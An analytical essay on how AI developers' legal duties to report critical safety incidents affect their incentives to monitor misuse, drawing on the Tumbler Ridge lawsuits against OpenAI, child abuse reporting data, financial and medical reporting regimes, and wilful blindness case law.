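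How much a developer can prevent depends on the kind of misuse. A classifier has many chances to detect someone who chats about an attack for weeks, but very few to detect someone who asks three careful questions about chemistry. The second person may also switch to a model on his own computer once the developer bans him.

### Why developers monitor anyway

Developers were looking for misuse before these laws applied, and most of what they find is unrelated to critical safety incidents. OpenAI published its findings on the Indonesian dating scam and the Russian influence campaign, though neither California nor New York required it to report them. Google's January 2025 report on the misuse of Gemini preceded both states' laws. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or about two a day, whereas a decade might pass without a critical safety incident.

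This everyday work changes the calculation because the same reviewers and much of the same software serve both purposes. Even with the duty to report, the developer in the first example gains from monitoring if catching ordinary misuse is worth more than $1.9 million a year to it. If that work is worth $3 million a year, the developer gains $1.1 million overall.

Part of that value lies in protecting the product. A fraudster who opens hundreds of accounts with stolen cards uses expensive computing time without paying for it. If a user finds a way round the model's refusals, others will copy it, and engineers can fix the weakness sooner if they see it in use. Large customers benefit too. A bank that puts confidential files into a chatbot will want the developer to notice if someone steals an employee's login, and a security team may use a developer's reports on hackers to improve its own defences.

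Reputation can also give a company reasons both to keep quiet and to report. Announcing that a criminal used its model is embarrassing, but Arlen and Kraakman point out that the market may punish a firm that detects wrongdoing and doesn't report it, for example when the firm's own customers are the victims. A published report can also discourage other criminals. Arlen and Kraakman observe that monitoring deters people only if they believe it is happening, and that a stockbroker often can't tell whether anyone is listening to his calls. A chatbot user often can't tell either, until the developer shows that it catches people.

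The people who run these systems also have motives other than money. Some OpenAI employees wanted to call the Canadian police about the future Tumbler Ridge attacker, although no law required it. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told reporters that he thinks about the attack and its victims every day, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). A company facing lawsuits has reason to express such feelings publicly, but that does not mean they are false.

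These motives explain why a developer monitors at all, but they explain less well how hard it looks for the worst cases. Suppose a developer already runs a system that catches scams and is considering an extra classifier for questions about nerve agents. The extra classifier won't catch any fraudsters or reassure many banks. It will produce many false alarms about chemistry homework and, very rarely, a discovery that could bring the company enormous legal trouble. The original formula is roughly right for that decision, unless the developer expects to prevent attacks or its staff care about doing so.

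The commercial case is also weaker for some companies. A start-up with few customers must spread the cost of reviewers over much less revenue. A developer that only publishes its model's weights can't sell a safer service to a bank, because it doesn't run a service.

### What the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits rely on

Lawsuits may be the largest part of R, and the best evidence about them comes from the Tumbler Ridge shooting. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account eight months earlier without telling the police. The 18-year-old shot her mother and stepbrother at home, then killed an educational assistant and five pupils aged 12 and 13 at her former school before killing herself, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which relays a Guardian report.

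Relatives and victims filed seven lawsuits in April 2026. On 2 September, teachers, students and a principal who had been at the school filed more in federal court in California. The September plaintiffs base their case on OpenAI's own monitoring. They allege that the automated system flagged the user for "gun violence activity and attack planning", that an internal safety team recommended passing the conversations to law enforcement, and that the company's leaders vetoed the recommendation. The plaintiffs call this a "conscious decision" not to warn anyone, an accusation they could not make against a company that had never monitored conversations.

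British Columbia sued OpenAI on 21 September, arguing that "one telephone call to the RCMP [Canada's national police] could have prevented the tragedy", as Owen reports in *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge* (2026). The province wants money for the costs of the attack, including a new school and mental health care, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. Its claim that leaders overruled the safety team draws on OpenAI whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal.

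Who made the decision remains disputed. The September plaintiffs blame Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, and claim that his team rejected the advice to alert police (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). OpenAI denies this. Kwon told Bloomberg, The Straits Times' source, that it was "absolutely false" to say Lehane had been involved in the original decision or that the company's investigators report to him. The plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI was protecting its brand. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has publicly apologised for not reporting the account.

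British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, complained that OpenAI had refused to share the attacker's conversations with the province, as Weichel reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (2026). A company can refuse a government's request much more easily than a court order. American courts can order a company to hand over relevant records, including flags, reviewers' notes and messages between executives. The liability enhancement effect depends on courts having this power, because records that outsiders can never obtain can't raise a company's legal costs.

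Nobody yet knows how large those costs will be. The April cases were still under way in September, and the plaintiffs may fail to prove that OpenAI owed them a duty or that a call would have saved anyone. But other developers' lawyers can already see what kind of evidence a safety team produces.

### Look less, or act on what they see?

A cautious lawyer could conclude from these cases that flagging conversations creates legal risk. If OpenAI had run no classifier for violence, the plaintiffs would have had no alert, recommendation or veto to point to. They would have had to persuade a court that the company should have been reading private conversations, which is harder. Without shutting down its monitoring, the company could reduce this risk in ways outsiders would struggle to notice, such as raising the classifier's threshold, deleting conversations sooner, or asking reviewers to give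 their opinions by telephone instead of in writing.

The opposite conclusion is that a developer should keep its classifiers and lower its threshold for contacting the authorities. The September plaintiffs' central complaint is that OpenAI knew and chose not to call the police. If it had called in June 2025, it might still have faced a lawsuit after an attack, but not one about a conscious decision to warn nobody.

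OpenAI's public conduct fits this second view better. It has loosened its criteria for referrals, and it reported the user in the Florida case. But OpenAI is under intense scrutiny, and dismantling its monitoring after eight deaths would have been almost impossible to defend. A less famous developer that has never had such a case could decide to monitor less without attracting attention.

Not looking is also an uncertain defence. A claim that a product is defective doesn't require proof that someone inside the company flagged the problem, and a jury may have little sympathy for a company that chose not to know. Courts may even treat that choice as knowledge, under the doctrine of wilful blindness.

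Whether a developer chooses to look may depend on how confident it is that it will handle its flags well. Suppose a developer expects a serious attack to bring legal costs of $2 million if it flagged the attacker and warned the police, $30 million if it flagged the attacker and did nothing, and $10 million if it never looked. If it fails to act on a share s of the flags that matter, its expected cost from looking is 2(1 − s) + 30s million dollars. Looking is then cheaper than not looking as long as s is below two-sevenths, or about 29 per cent.

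A developer with enough trained reviewers can probably stay under that limit, so the lawsuits give it a reason to look and to act. A developer with 18,000 unread conversations probably can't. It could hire more reviewers, but flagging fewer conversations is cheaper, so the same lawsuits could give it a reason to detect less. The figures are invented, but these incentives hold as long as never looking costs more than acting on a flag and less than ignoring one.

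The answer also depends on what the developer would have to report. Warning the police about a threatening user takes some staff time and may draw a privacy complaint, but it may save lives. In a report under SB 53 after a mass-casualty attack, however, the company tells the state that its model materially contributed to the harm. Tumbler Ridge suggests that developers will warn the police more often when staying silent becomes riskier for them, but it gives much less reason to expect them to search harder for harms to which their own models contributed.

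Referral counts can't show whether developers are monitoring more or less. If a company raises its classifier's threshold but refers a larger share of the users it still flags, its police referrals could rise even as it detects fewer dangerous users. An outsider would need to know how many conversations the company screened, how many it flagged and how many flags a person read to detect this.

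## What happened under older laws that tie reporting to knowledge?

Under older laws that tie reporting to knowledge, how much companies report depends heavily on how hard they look, and some look far harder than others. In 2023 Google sent the US authorities 1.47 million reports of suspected child sexual abuse material, while Apple sent 267. Banks, which must monitor as well as report, file so many reports that their regulator has asked for fewer.

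The older laws differ both in what starts the duty to report and in whether they add a duty to search.

| Regime | What starts the duty to report | Must the company search? |
|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material | "Actual knowledge" of facts showing an apparent offence | No |
| Drugs | Receiving information about a serious, unexpected side effect | Partly, by reviewing published studies, for example |
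| Medical devices | Information that "reasonably suggests" a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury | Partly, by investigating events it hears about |
| Banking | The bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" a crime | Yes |
| Health data | A breach that the organisation knew of or would have found with "reasonable diligence" | Yes, under a separate security rule |
| Consumer products | Information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a product is dangerous | Only by following up complaints and similar warnings |

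### Child sexual abuse material

The federal law on child sexual abuse material has the closest wording to California's "discovering". Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022), section 2258A of title 18, an online provider must report as soon as reasonably possible after "obtaining actual knowledge" of facts that show an apparent offence. The provider has to know the facts, but doesn't have to conclude that a crime took place. It reports to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that makes the reports available to the police.

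The section does not require a provider to monitor its users or to "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for offences, partly because courts might treat a compelled search as a government search. It also leaves the contents of a report to the provider's "sole discretion", so a company can comply without identifying the user. A provider faces a fine only if it "knowingly and willfully" fails to report. U.S. Congress' *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), known as the REPORT Act, raised the maximum fine for a first failure from $150,000 to $850,000 for the largest providers and to $600,000 for others.

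The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Members of the public sent less than 1 per cent of them. More than 2,000 companies have registered to submit reports, but only about 300 submitted any that year, and five of those sent over three quarters of the total.

The figures below come from the companies' own transparency pages, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026), and the West Virginia Attorney General's Office's *West Virginia lawsuit against Apple for allowing child sexual abuse materials*. They cover different periods, so only figures for the same period are directly comparable.

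| Company | Period | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 2023 | More than 30.6 million |
| Google | 2023 | 1.47 million |
| Apple | 2023 | 267 |
| Meta | 2025 | Nearly 11 million |
| TikTok | 2025 | More than 3.6 million |
| Amazon AI Services | 2025 | About 1.1 million |
| Snapchat | 2025 | More than 752,000 |
| xAI | 2025 | More than 135,000 |
| OpenAI | January to June 2026 | 126,597 |
| Anthropic | January to June 2026 | 15,079 |

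Size can't explain Apple's low figure, because people use more than two billion of its devices. The figure is partly explained by the type of product, since iCloud mostly holds private files, while strangers can see posts on a social network and complain about them. Google is a fairer comparison than Meta because it also stores private files, although it runs YouTube as well. Google still sent about 5,500 times as many reports as Apple, and much of that gap is probably due to how much each company scans.

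Some people at Apple seem to have understood this. iDrop News' *West Virginia Sues Apple, Alleging iCloud is a 'Safe Haven' for CSAM* quotes an internal message from an employee named Friedman, who wrote that the company had "chosen to not know in enough places" that it couldn't tell how much of this material it carried. West Virginia sued Apple in February 2026 for failing to use available detection tools. The Record's *West Virginia sues Apple for alleged child sexual abuse material failures* explains that the state relies on its consumer protection law because federal reporting law doesn't require such tools. A federal court has since sent the case back to state court, and Apple is appealing that decision.

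Among AI developers, OpenAI's numbers have changed the most. It sent 947 reports in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025). The number of reports rose 79-fold, but the pieces of content they covered rose only 23-fold, from 3,252 to 74,559. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in August 2025 that its weekly users had quadrupled in a year, so reported content per user rose roughly sixfold. Better detection may explain much of that increase, but people may also have uploaded more images or misused the product more often. The content count may also include duplicates, because OpenAI may report the same item more than once if it finds it in different places.

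Anthropic (2026) gives better evidence about searching because it separates reports by how the company found the material. Of Anthropic's 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of each uploaded file with a list of known illegal files. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new material. Together these tools produced 97 per cent of the reports, and federal law required neither. OpenAI sent over eight times as many reports in the same six months, but ChatGPT has far more users and can generate images, so the difference doesn't show that OpenAI searches harder.

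A high number of reports can also be misleading. Amazon AI Services sent about 1.1 million reports in 2025 after scanning data it had collected for training AI models. Company staff later reviewed them and found that 99.6 per cent were false alarms, confirming only 4,376, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). None of the reports gave the police enough information to act on. An Amazon representative told NCMEC that the company's systems were "intentionally designed not to collect or retain" information about the content or the user.

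Companies can also lawfully reduce what they are able to know. Meta's reports fell by almost two thirds between 2023 and 2025. Global Child Exploitation Policy's *2024 CyberTipline data highlights* relays two causes that NCMEC gave for the wider fall in reports in 2024. One was Meta's adoption of end-to-end encryption, which stops a company from reading its users' messages. The other was "bundling", which combines related reports into one, so not all of the fall represents lost information. An AI developer that publishes its model's weights gives up knowledge in a similar way.

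A duty to report can still produce many reports without requiring companies to search. The REPORT Act added child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children to the offences that providers must report, without changing the actual-knowledge trigger. Between 2024 and 2025, reports of enticement rose by 158 per cent to 1.4 million, and reports of trafficking rose by 323 per cent. NCMEC attributes much of this to the new duty. Companies had probably been seeing many of these cases without reporting them, as OpenAI did with the Tumbler Ridge account. However, the Senate Judiciary Committee describes "consistency and quality issues" with nearly 1.2 million of Meta's reports on these two subjects, many of which the police couldn't pursue.

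Reports improved after outside pressure. Senator Chuck Grassley, the committee's chairman, wrote to eight companies in April 2026 about their reporting. By August, Amazon had introduced human review and withdrawn its false alarms, and xAI had resubmitted old reports with details of the users involved. NCMEC told Grassley that all eight companies had improved. Grassley could press them only because NCMEC receives every report and can compare one company with another. California's emergency office will struggle to compare companies this way if it receives one or two reports in a decade.

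NCMEC can also spot companies that aren't looking hard enough by comparing the reports they send with the reports the public sends about them. Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, sent far fewer reports of groups that coerce children into harming themselves than the public sent about Roblox. The company was either missing a problem that outsiders had noticed or not reporting it. This check would be much weaker for AI misuse, because a victim of a chemical attack usually doesn't know that a chatbot helped the attacker.

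AI misuse is also harder to recognise. A known illegal image is illegal wherever it appears, so software can identify it by its fingerprint, but the same question about a toxic gas can come from an attacker or a chemistry student. So although the figures on child abuse material are good evidence that voluntary searching varies enormously between companies, an AI developer that searched would probably find less than those figures suggest.

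### Drugs and medical devices

A drug company must report a serious and unexpected side effect to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 15 calendar days of receiving word of it (21 CFR 314.80). Makers of medical devices usually have 30 days to report after they "become aware" of information suggesting that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury (21 CFR 803.50). A device maker becomes aware when any of its employees does. Both state AI laws leave open whether one employee's knowledge counts as the company's.

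Drug companies and device makers must do more than wait for complaints, but they don't have to search hospital records for harm. Drug companies must review published studies and keep written procedures for surveillance. Device makers must investigate each event they learn of and try to obtain any missing facts.

Most side effects still go unreported. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006), Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the number of reactions researchers found, for example by following patients closely, with the number that reached a reporting system. The median under-reporting rate was 94 per cent overall and 85 per cent in 19 studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs.

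These figures mostly concern doctors, who often have no legal duty to report and may not realise that a drug caused a patient's illness. The figures don't show that drug companies conceal 94 per cent of what they know.

Newer studies of manufacturers find a smaller problem. *Drug Manufacturers' Delayed Disclosure of Serious and Unexpected Adverse Events* (Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic, 2015) examined about 1.6 million reports that companies sent the FDA between 2004 and 2014. Around 10 per cent missed the 15-day deadline, and reports involving a death were more likely to be late. *Late Adverse Event Reporting from Medical Device Manufacturers* (Everhart and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 4 million reports. About 71 per cent arrived on time, about 14 per cent arrived late, and the rest had missing or invalid dates. Both studies could count only events that companies eventually reported,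 so neither shows how many they hid.

Reporting works much better when the event is obvious. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the US aviation regulator. Pilots usually notice these collisions, and at least ten other reporting systems supplement the main one. A drug's side effect is easier to miss because it can look like an ordinary illness. AI misuse is similarly easy to miss, since an attack carried out with a chatbot's help may look the same as one carried out without it.

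In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build a system for active surveillance instead of relying only on reports. The system, Sentinel, lets the agency send questions to insurers and health organisations, which run them on their own patient records and return the results. An early use was to study dabigatran, a blood thinner approved in 2010. The FDA had received a large number of reports of serious bleeding, but doctors may have been reporting more because the drug was new. An analysis of Sentinel's pilot data found no higher bleeding rates than with warfarin, the older treatment. A later FDA study of elderly patients found more bleeding in the stomach and gut but fewer strokes. Active surveillance gave the agency rates it could compare, which reports alone could not, but it took more than one study to get a reasonably full answer.

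Sentinel works because insurers already keep records of both the drug and the illness. No such records connect chatbot conversations with later crimes, because developers hold the conversations and the police investigate the crimes. An AI version of Sentinel would need access to developers' logs, and it would cover only the models that developers run themselves.

### Banks

Banks must report a transaction of $5,000 or more if they know, suspect, or have "reason to suspect" that it involves money from crime or has certain other warning signs, such as no apparent lawful purpose (31 CFR 1020.320). "Reason to suspect" is close to New York's reasonable-belief wording, because the duty applies even if a bank sincerely overlooked what its records suggest. A bank normally has 30 days from first detecting the facts to file a suspicious activity report.

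In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act combines a duty to report with a duty to monitor. Banks must run an anti-money-laundering programme with internal controls, a compliance officer, staff training and independent testing. In practice, large banks use software to score transactions and employees to review the alerts, much as AI developers use classifiers and human reviewers.

Because banks have a duty to monitor transactions, prosecutors could treat TD Bank's failure to do so as an offence in itself. The US Department of Justice announced in October 2024 that the bank had left 92 per cent of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion in total, unmonitored for more than six years. The bank pleaded guilty to criminal charges, and the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that receives banks' reports, imposed a separate penalty of $1.3 billion. If an AI developer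 screened only 8 per cent of its model's use, California could not penalise it for that unless it had promised more or misled people about it.

Banks and other businesses such as casinos filed 4.8 million reports of suspicious activity in the 2025 financial year, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The 2025 total is about 13,000 reports a day.

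Banks have long complained that they file many suspicious activity reports only to protect themselves. A bank faces little risk if it reports an innocent customer, but may face a large penalty if it fails to report a guilty one. For *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 institutions. They had reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed more than 640,000 reports. Among the banks that kept track, the police followed up on a median of 4 per cent of the reports.

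The institute has an interest in lighter rules, and its measure misses most of the ways investigators use the reports. Investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank, and FinCEN counted 63.9 million searches of its data in 2025. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, traced 11.7 per cent of their new investigations to a filing in the database. Nearly nine tenths of those filings were suspicious activity reports, so about one investigation in ten began with such a report. The main suspect appeared in the database in almost 89 per cent of new cases, but that doesn't mean a filing helped, because the database also includes routine reports of large cash transactions.

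Takáts models the banks' complaint formally in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). In his model, banks see imperfect signs of money laundering and pay a fine if they fail to report a transaction that turns out to be criminal. As the fine rises, banks start reporting transactions that look less suspicious. Eventually they report so many that the government can't tell which ones they really suspect, so it gets less information from more reports. Takáts suggests lowering the fines and charging banks a fee for each report.

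Suppose a bank has 100 transactions that look highly suspicious, half of them criminal, and 9,900 that look slightly odd, 50 of them criminal. If it reports only the first group, half of its reports involve a crime. If it reports everything, it covers all 100 crimes, but only one report in 100 involves a crime. Investigators with time to read 200 reports would then expect to find two crimes instead of 50, unless they had some way to sort the reports.

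FinCEN has accepted part of this complaint. In October 2025 it told banks to file fewer reports, according to *FinCEN continues US deregulatory push, telling banks to file fewer reports* (Rubenfeld, 2025). Mondaq's *Suspicious Activity Reports* explains that the guidance favours valuable information over routine filings based only on the size of a transaction.

Over-reporting is unlikely under the present state AI laws because few events meet the definition of a critical safety incident. It would become a serious risk if a state required developers to report every conversation that gave them reason to suspect a planned crime. Banks work with amounts, dates and customers whose identities they have checked, while a developer would often have only an email address and a few sentences that might be fiction. The banking rules also show that a government can compel an industry to monitor, and punish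 it for monitoring badly, without first proving that it missed a particular crime.

### Health data and consumer products

The rules for hospitals and health insurers go further than the banks' trigger because they also cover breaches an organisation should have known about. Under 45 CFR 164.404, an organisation is treated as discovering a data breach on the first day it knows of the breach or "by exercising reasonable diligence would have known". It must tell the affected patients without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovery. The organisation is treated as knowing what any employee or agent knows, unless that person committed the breach.

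Suppose an intruder enters a hospital's records on 1 March. The staff notice on 1 June, but a normal weekly check of the access logs would have revealed the intruder on 8 March. If the deadline depended on actual knowledge, the hospital would have until 31 July to tell patients. Under the reasonable-diligence rule, the deadline is 7 May, before the staff have noticed the intruder.

A separate security rule requires these organisations to review their access logs regularly, which helps regulators judge what a diligent hospital would do. Regulators can also enforce that rule directly. In 2017 Memorial Healthcare System in Florida paid $5.5 million to settle a case after somebody used a former employee's login to open patients' records every day for a year. The Department of Health and Human Services accused it of failing to review its logs regularly, although its own risk assessments had identified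 the danger.

In 2022, organisations reported 626 breaches affecting at least 500 people each and about 64,000 smaller ones, according to the department's annual report to Congress. The rule produces many reports, but we can't tell from these figures whether it makes organisations search harder for breaches, because there are no similar hospitals under a plain actual-knowledge rule to compare them with.

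The Consumer Product Safety Commission uses a similar idea. Manufacturers, importers and sellers must report at once when they have information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a dangerous defect. Under 16 CFR 1115.11, the commission treats a firm as knowing what it would have known if it had used "due care to ascertain the truth of complaints". The rule doesn't require a firm to look for injuries that nobody has mentioned, but a firm can't avoid the duty to report by ignoring the complaints it receives.

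In *United States v. Mirama Enterprises*, a federal appeals court considered in 2004 what a company should have learned from such complaints. Mirama sold juicers under the name Aroma Housewares. In 1998 it received 23 complaints that juicers had shattered, in some cases injuring people, but didn't report the problem until November. The courts held that the complaints gave it enough information to report, whether or not the juicer proved defective. The law punishes only a "knowing" failure, but defines knowledge to include what a reasonable person taking due care would have known. The company had to pay $300,000, and the appeals court counted each unreported juicer as a separate violation. SB 53 doesn't settle how to count violations.

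Mirama already had the complaints, so its case is of little help in judging a firm that receives none. Courts could easily apply the same reasoning to an AI developer that ignored a flagged conversation matching an attack in the news. They would find it much harder to decide whether a developer with no flags should have built a better classifier. Hospitals have a security rule and years of common practice to show what diligence means, but AI developers have far less of either. An unopened alert falls somewhere between an ignored flag and no flag at all. Under a reasonable-diligence rule, a court would have to decide only whether a careful company would have opened the alert, not whether software can "know" something.

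### Rewards for companies that find and disclose violations

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has tried to encourage companies to look for their own violations by reducing penalties, rather than by punishing ignorance more heavily. Under its audit policy, introduced in 1995, a company that finds its own violation can have its penalty reduced if it discloses the violation within 21 days, corrects it and meets several other conditions. The agency waives the part of the penalty that reflects the seriousness of the violation, but can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the law. If the company meets every condition except having found the violation through a systematic audit or similar programme, the agency reduces that part of the penalty by 75 per cent instead of waiving it.

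For example, a factory might face a penalty of $250,000, with $200,000 for the seriousness of the violation and $50,000 for the money it saved by not complying. It pays $50,000 if its regular audit finds the violation, but $100,000 if an employee finds it by chance. The policy therefore gives companies a financial reason to run an audit programme, as well as to disclose violations they happen to notice.

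In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Pfaff and Sanchirico tested whether the policy uncovers important violations by comparing cases that companies disclosed under it with cases the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically minor, and more likely to involve missing paperwork than pollution. Companies may have disclosed small problems and hidden large ones, or their audits may have been better at finding paperwork errors. The comparison can't separate these explanations because nobody knows which violations companies found and hid.

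In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Short and Toffel studied what makes companies come forward, using records of disclosures under the policy and information about inspections, enforcement and state laws. Facilities were more likely to disclose if they had recently faced enforcement measures, or if their state gave them immunity for violations they disclosed. Leniency seems to work better when companies believe an inspector might otherwise find the problem. The study was not an experiment, so some of the pattern could reflect other differences between the facilities that regulators inspected and those they didn't.

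In a second study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short compared facilities that disclosed violations with similar ones that didn't, before and after the disclosures. The disclosing facilities improved their compliance and environmental performance, and regulators shifted attention away from them. Matching similar facilities makes the comparison fairer, but a company that chooses to disclose may already have decided to clean up.

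*Do Environmental Audits Improve Long-Term Compliance?* (Evans, Liu and Stafford, 2011), however, found that auditing had no significant long-term effect on Michigan manufacturing plants' compliance with hazardous waste rules. Self-auditing may help some firms for a while without making much lasting difference to the average plant.

A similar policy for AI would offer companies less. The EPA can waive a penalty for the violation a company discovers, but under SB 53 the misuse of a model isn't itself a violation. California could mainly waive penalties for broken framework promises that a company found and disclosed, and those penalties are small. Waiving them also wouldn't stop victims from suing, and those lawsuits may worry a large developer much more.

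California also has no inspectors who might otherwise find the problem. Wei and Heim point out that reporting systems rarely both help an industry learn and hold companies responsible, because the threat of fines can deter people from reporting. Short and Toffel's results suggest that removing the threat altogether would not help, at least where companies disclose because they expect to be caught.

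The EPA's policy also gives a company no penalty reduction for a violation it finds through monitoring the law already requires. If state legislators copied that condition and imposed a broad monitoring duty on AI developers, a developer that found its own breach through the required monitoring would get no leniency for disclosing it.

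## Could wilful blindness make a developer liable for not looking?

A developer that strongly suspects its model played a part in an attack, and deliberately avoids checking, could probably be liable as if it had known. Wilful blindness requires a suspicion about a particular fact, and knowing in a general way that people misuse chatbots isn't enough, so a developer that simply never built a monitoring system probably wouldn't be liable on this basis. No court has yet applied the doctrine to either state's frontier AI law, so any prediction rests on cases about smuggling, deep fryers, counterfeit jewellery and online video.

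### The two-part test

The classic American case is *United States v. Jewell*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1976. A stranger in Tijuana had offered Jewell $100 to drive a car into the United States. Jewell thought the car probably contained something illegal and knew of a hidden compartment behind the back seat, but he denied knowing what was inside. The compartment held 110 pounds of marijuana. The crime required him to have acted "knowingly", and the court upheld his conviction because a jury could find that he had stayed ignorant on purpose.

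The Supreme Court settled the modern test for wilful blindness in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, bought a deep fryer made by the French firm SEB and copied everything except its cosmetic features. The fryer it chose was made for a foreign market and carried no American patent markings. Pentalpha's chief executive held American patents and knew that products made for foreign markets usually lacked these markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to search for patents without telling him that it had copied SEB's design. The lawyer found nothing, and Pentalpha began selling its copies to an American brand.

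Pentalpha was liable only if it knew that it was leading others to infringe a patent. Eight of the nine justices held that wilful blindness counts as knowledge. To be wilfully blind, a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must "take deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact". The justices could think of no reason for keeping the lawyer ignorant except "to manufacture a claim of plausible deniability".

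The lower court had used a looser test, under which deliberate indifference to a known risk was enough. The Supreme Court rejected that test because it would cover people who were only reckless. The following table applies each state of mind to a developer after a gas attack.

| State of mind | Meaning | What happens at the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Should have known of the risk, but didn't | Nobody thinks of checking the company's records, though a careful company would |
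| Recklessness | Knows of a substantial and unjustified risk | A manager realises that the attacker may have used the model, but never gets round to a search |
| Wilful blindness | Believes the fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it | The manager is nearly sure that he used the model and tells staff not to search |
| Actual knowledge | Is aware of the fact | A reviewer finds his conversations |

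Several appeals courts treat a deliberate failure to investigate a strong suspicion as wilful blindness. This weakens an argument a developer might make, that not looking is usually an omission and so it took no "action" to avoid the truth. The most damaging evidence against Pentalpha was also an omission, its failure to tell the lawyer something. But a regulator would need emails or witnesses to prove that somebody decided not to investigate.

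The harder requirement for a regulator to prove is that the developer believed an incident was highly probable. Suppose a developer thinks that 1,000 people a month ask its model for help with toxic gases, and that one in 100,000 of them will go on to attack a crowd. The developer is certain that misuse is happening, but it believes there is only a 1 per cent chance of an attack in any month. It can't be wilfully blind to a critical safety incident that it considers so unlikely. After an attack, the developer's estimate of the probability that its model was involved can rise quickly, for example if the police announce that the attacker used a chatbot and the developer's product is by far the most popular. Wilful blindness is therefore much more likely to matter in the days after an attack than in the months before it.

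Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented in *Global-Tech*, as he had in *Jewell* when he was an appeals judge. "Willful blindness is not knowledge," he wrote, and judges should not stretch a law that requires knowledge to cover something else. A person can think a fact highly probable and still conclude that it is false. Kennedy also suggested that blame might depend on why someone stays ignorant. A developer that leaves conversations unread to protect its users' privacy has a better reason than one that fears having to file a report. The majority's test does not formally allow for good motives, but a real privacy policy, adopted before any suspicion arose, would make deliberate avoidance harder to prove.

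Legislators can avoid much of this argument by defining knowledge more broadly. The False Claims Act, which penalises people who cheat the federal government, defines "knowingly" to include actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. The Supreme Court held in a 2023 case about the supermarket chain SuperValu that a defendant's own beliefs matter under this definition, so it doesn't cover honest carelessness. But it would probably cover the manager in the table who saw a serious risk and never got round to searching. California and New York put no such definition in their frontier AI laws.

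### General awareness and specific suspicion

Online platforms, like AI developers, know that some customers break the law but often don't know which ones. In *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010), the jeweller Tiffany argued that eBay was liable for counterfeit jewellery on its site. Trademark law makes a company liable if it keeps supplying a service to someone it "knows or has reason to know" is infringing. eBay admitted that it knew in general about the counterfeits.

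The appeals court held that this was not enough, according to the opinion available from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. To be liable, eBay had to know, or have reason to know, about particular sellers. It had removed the listings and suspended the repeat offenders it learned about. But the court added that a platform with reason to suspect infringement may not avoid learning of particular sales by "looking the other way".

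Tiffany warned that this rule would leave eBay with no incentive to search for counterfeits. The court replied that eBay already had one, because cheated buyers might leave, and that it had spent millions of dollars on the problem. The trial judge had treated this spending as evidence against wilful blindness, as Stanford CIS (2008) explains, and had warned that a wider definition would turn it into a test of general knowledge. A developer can likewise cite its monitoring of users, which helps to show that it wasn't trying to stay ignorant even if the detection system is imperfect.

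The appeals court in *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012) applied similar reasoning to copyright. YouTube's employees had estimated that 75 to 80 per cent of its streams contained copyrighted material, but the court held that such estimates could not by themselves prove knowledge of particular infringing videos. Emails about individual clips were more dangerous for YouTube. In one, a founder wanted to keep a CNN clip of the space shuttle online until the network complained.

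The court also distinguished wilful blindness from a duty to search. Copyright law expressly lets platforms keep their legal protection without monitoring. The judges held that this rule limits the wilful blindness doctrine but does not abolish it, because "willful blindness cannot be defined as an affirmative duty to monitor" (Harvard (2012)). The case went back to the trial court, which ruled for YouTube in 2013.

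Hall Approved's *Capitol Records, LLC v. Vimeo, LLC* reports a later case, in which an appeals court ruled in 2016 that an employee having watched a video with a recognisable song was not enough to show that the video was obviously infringing. Vimeo had also checked videos for stolen pictures but not for stolen music, and the court did not accept that this amounted to a policy of wilful blindness. By analogy, a developer that screens for fraud but not for chemical weapons wouldn't be wilfully blind merely because it could have extended its screening.

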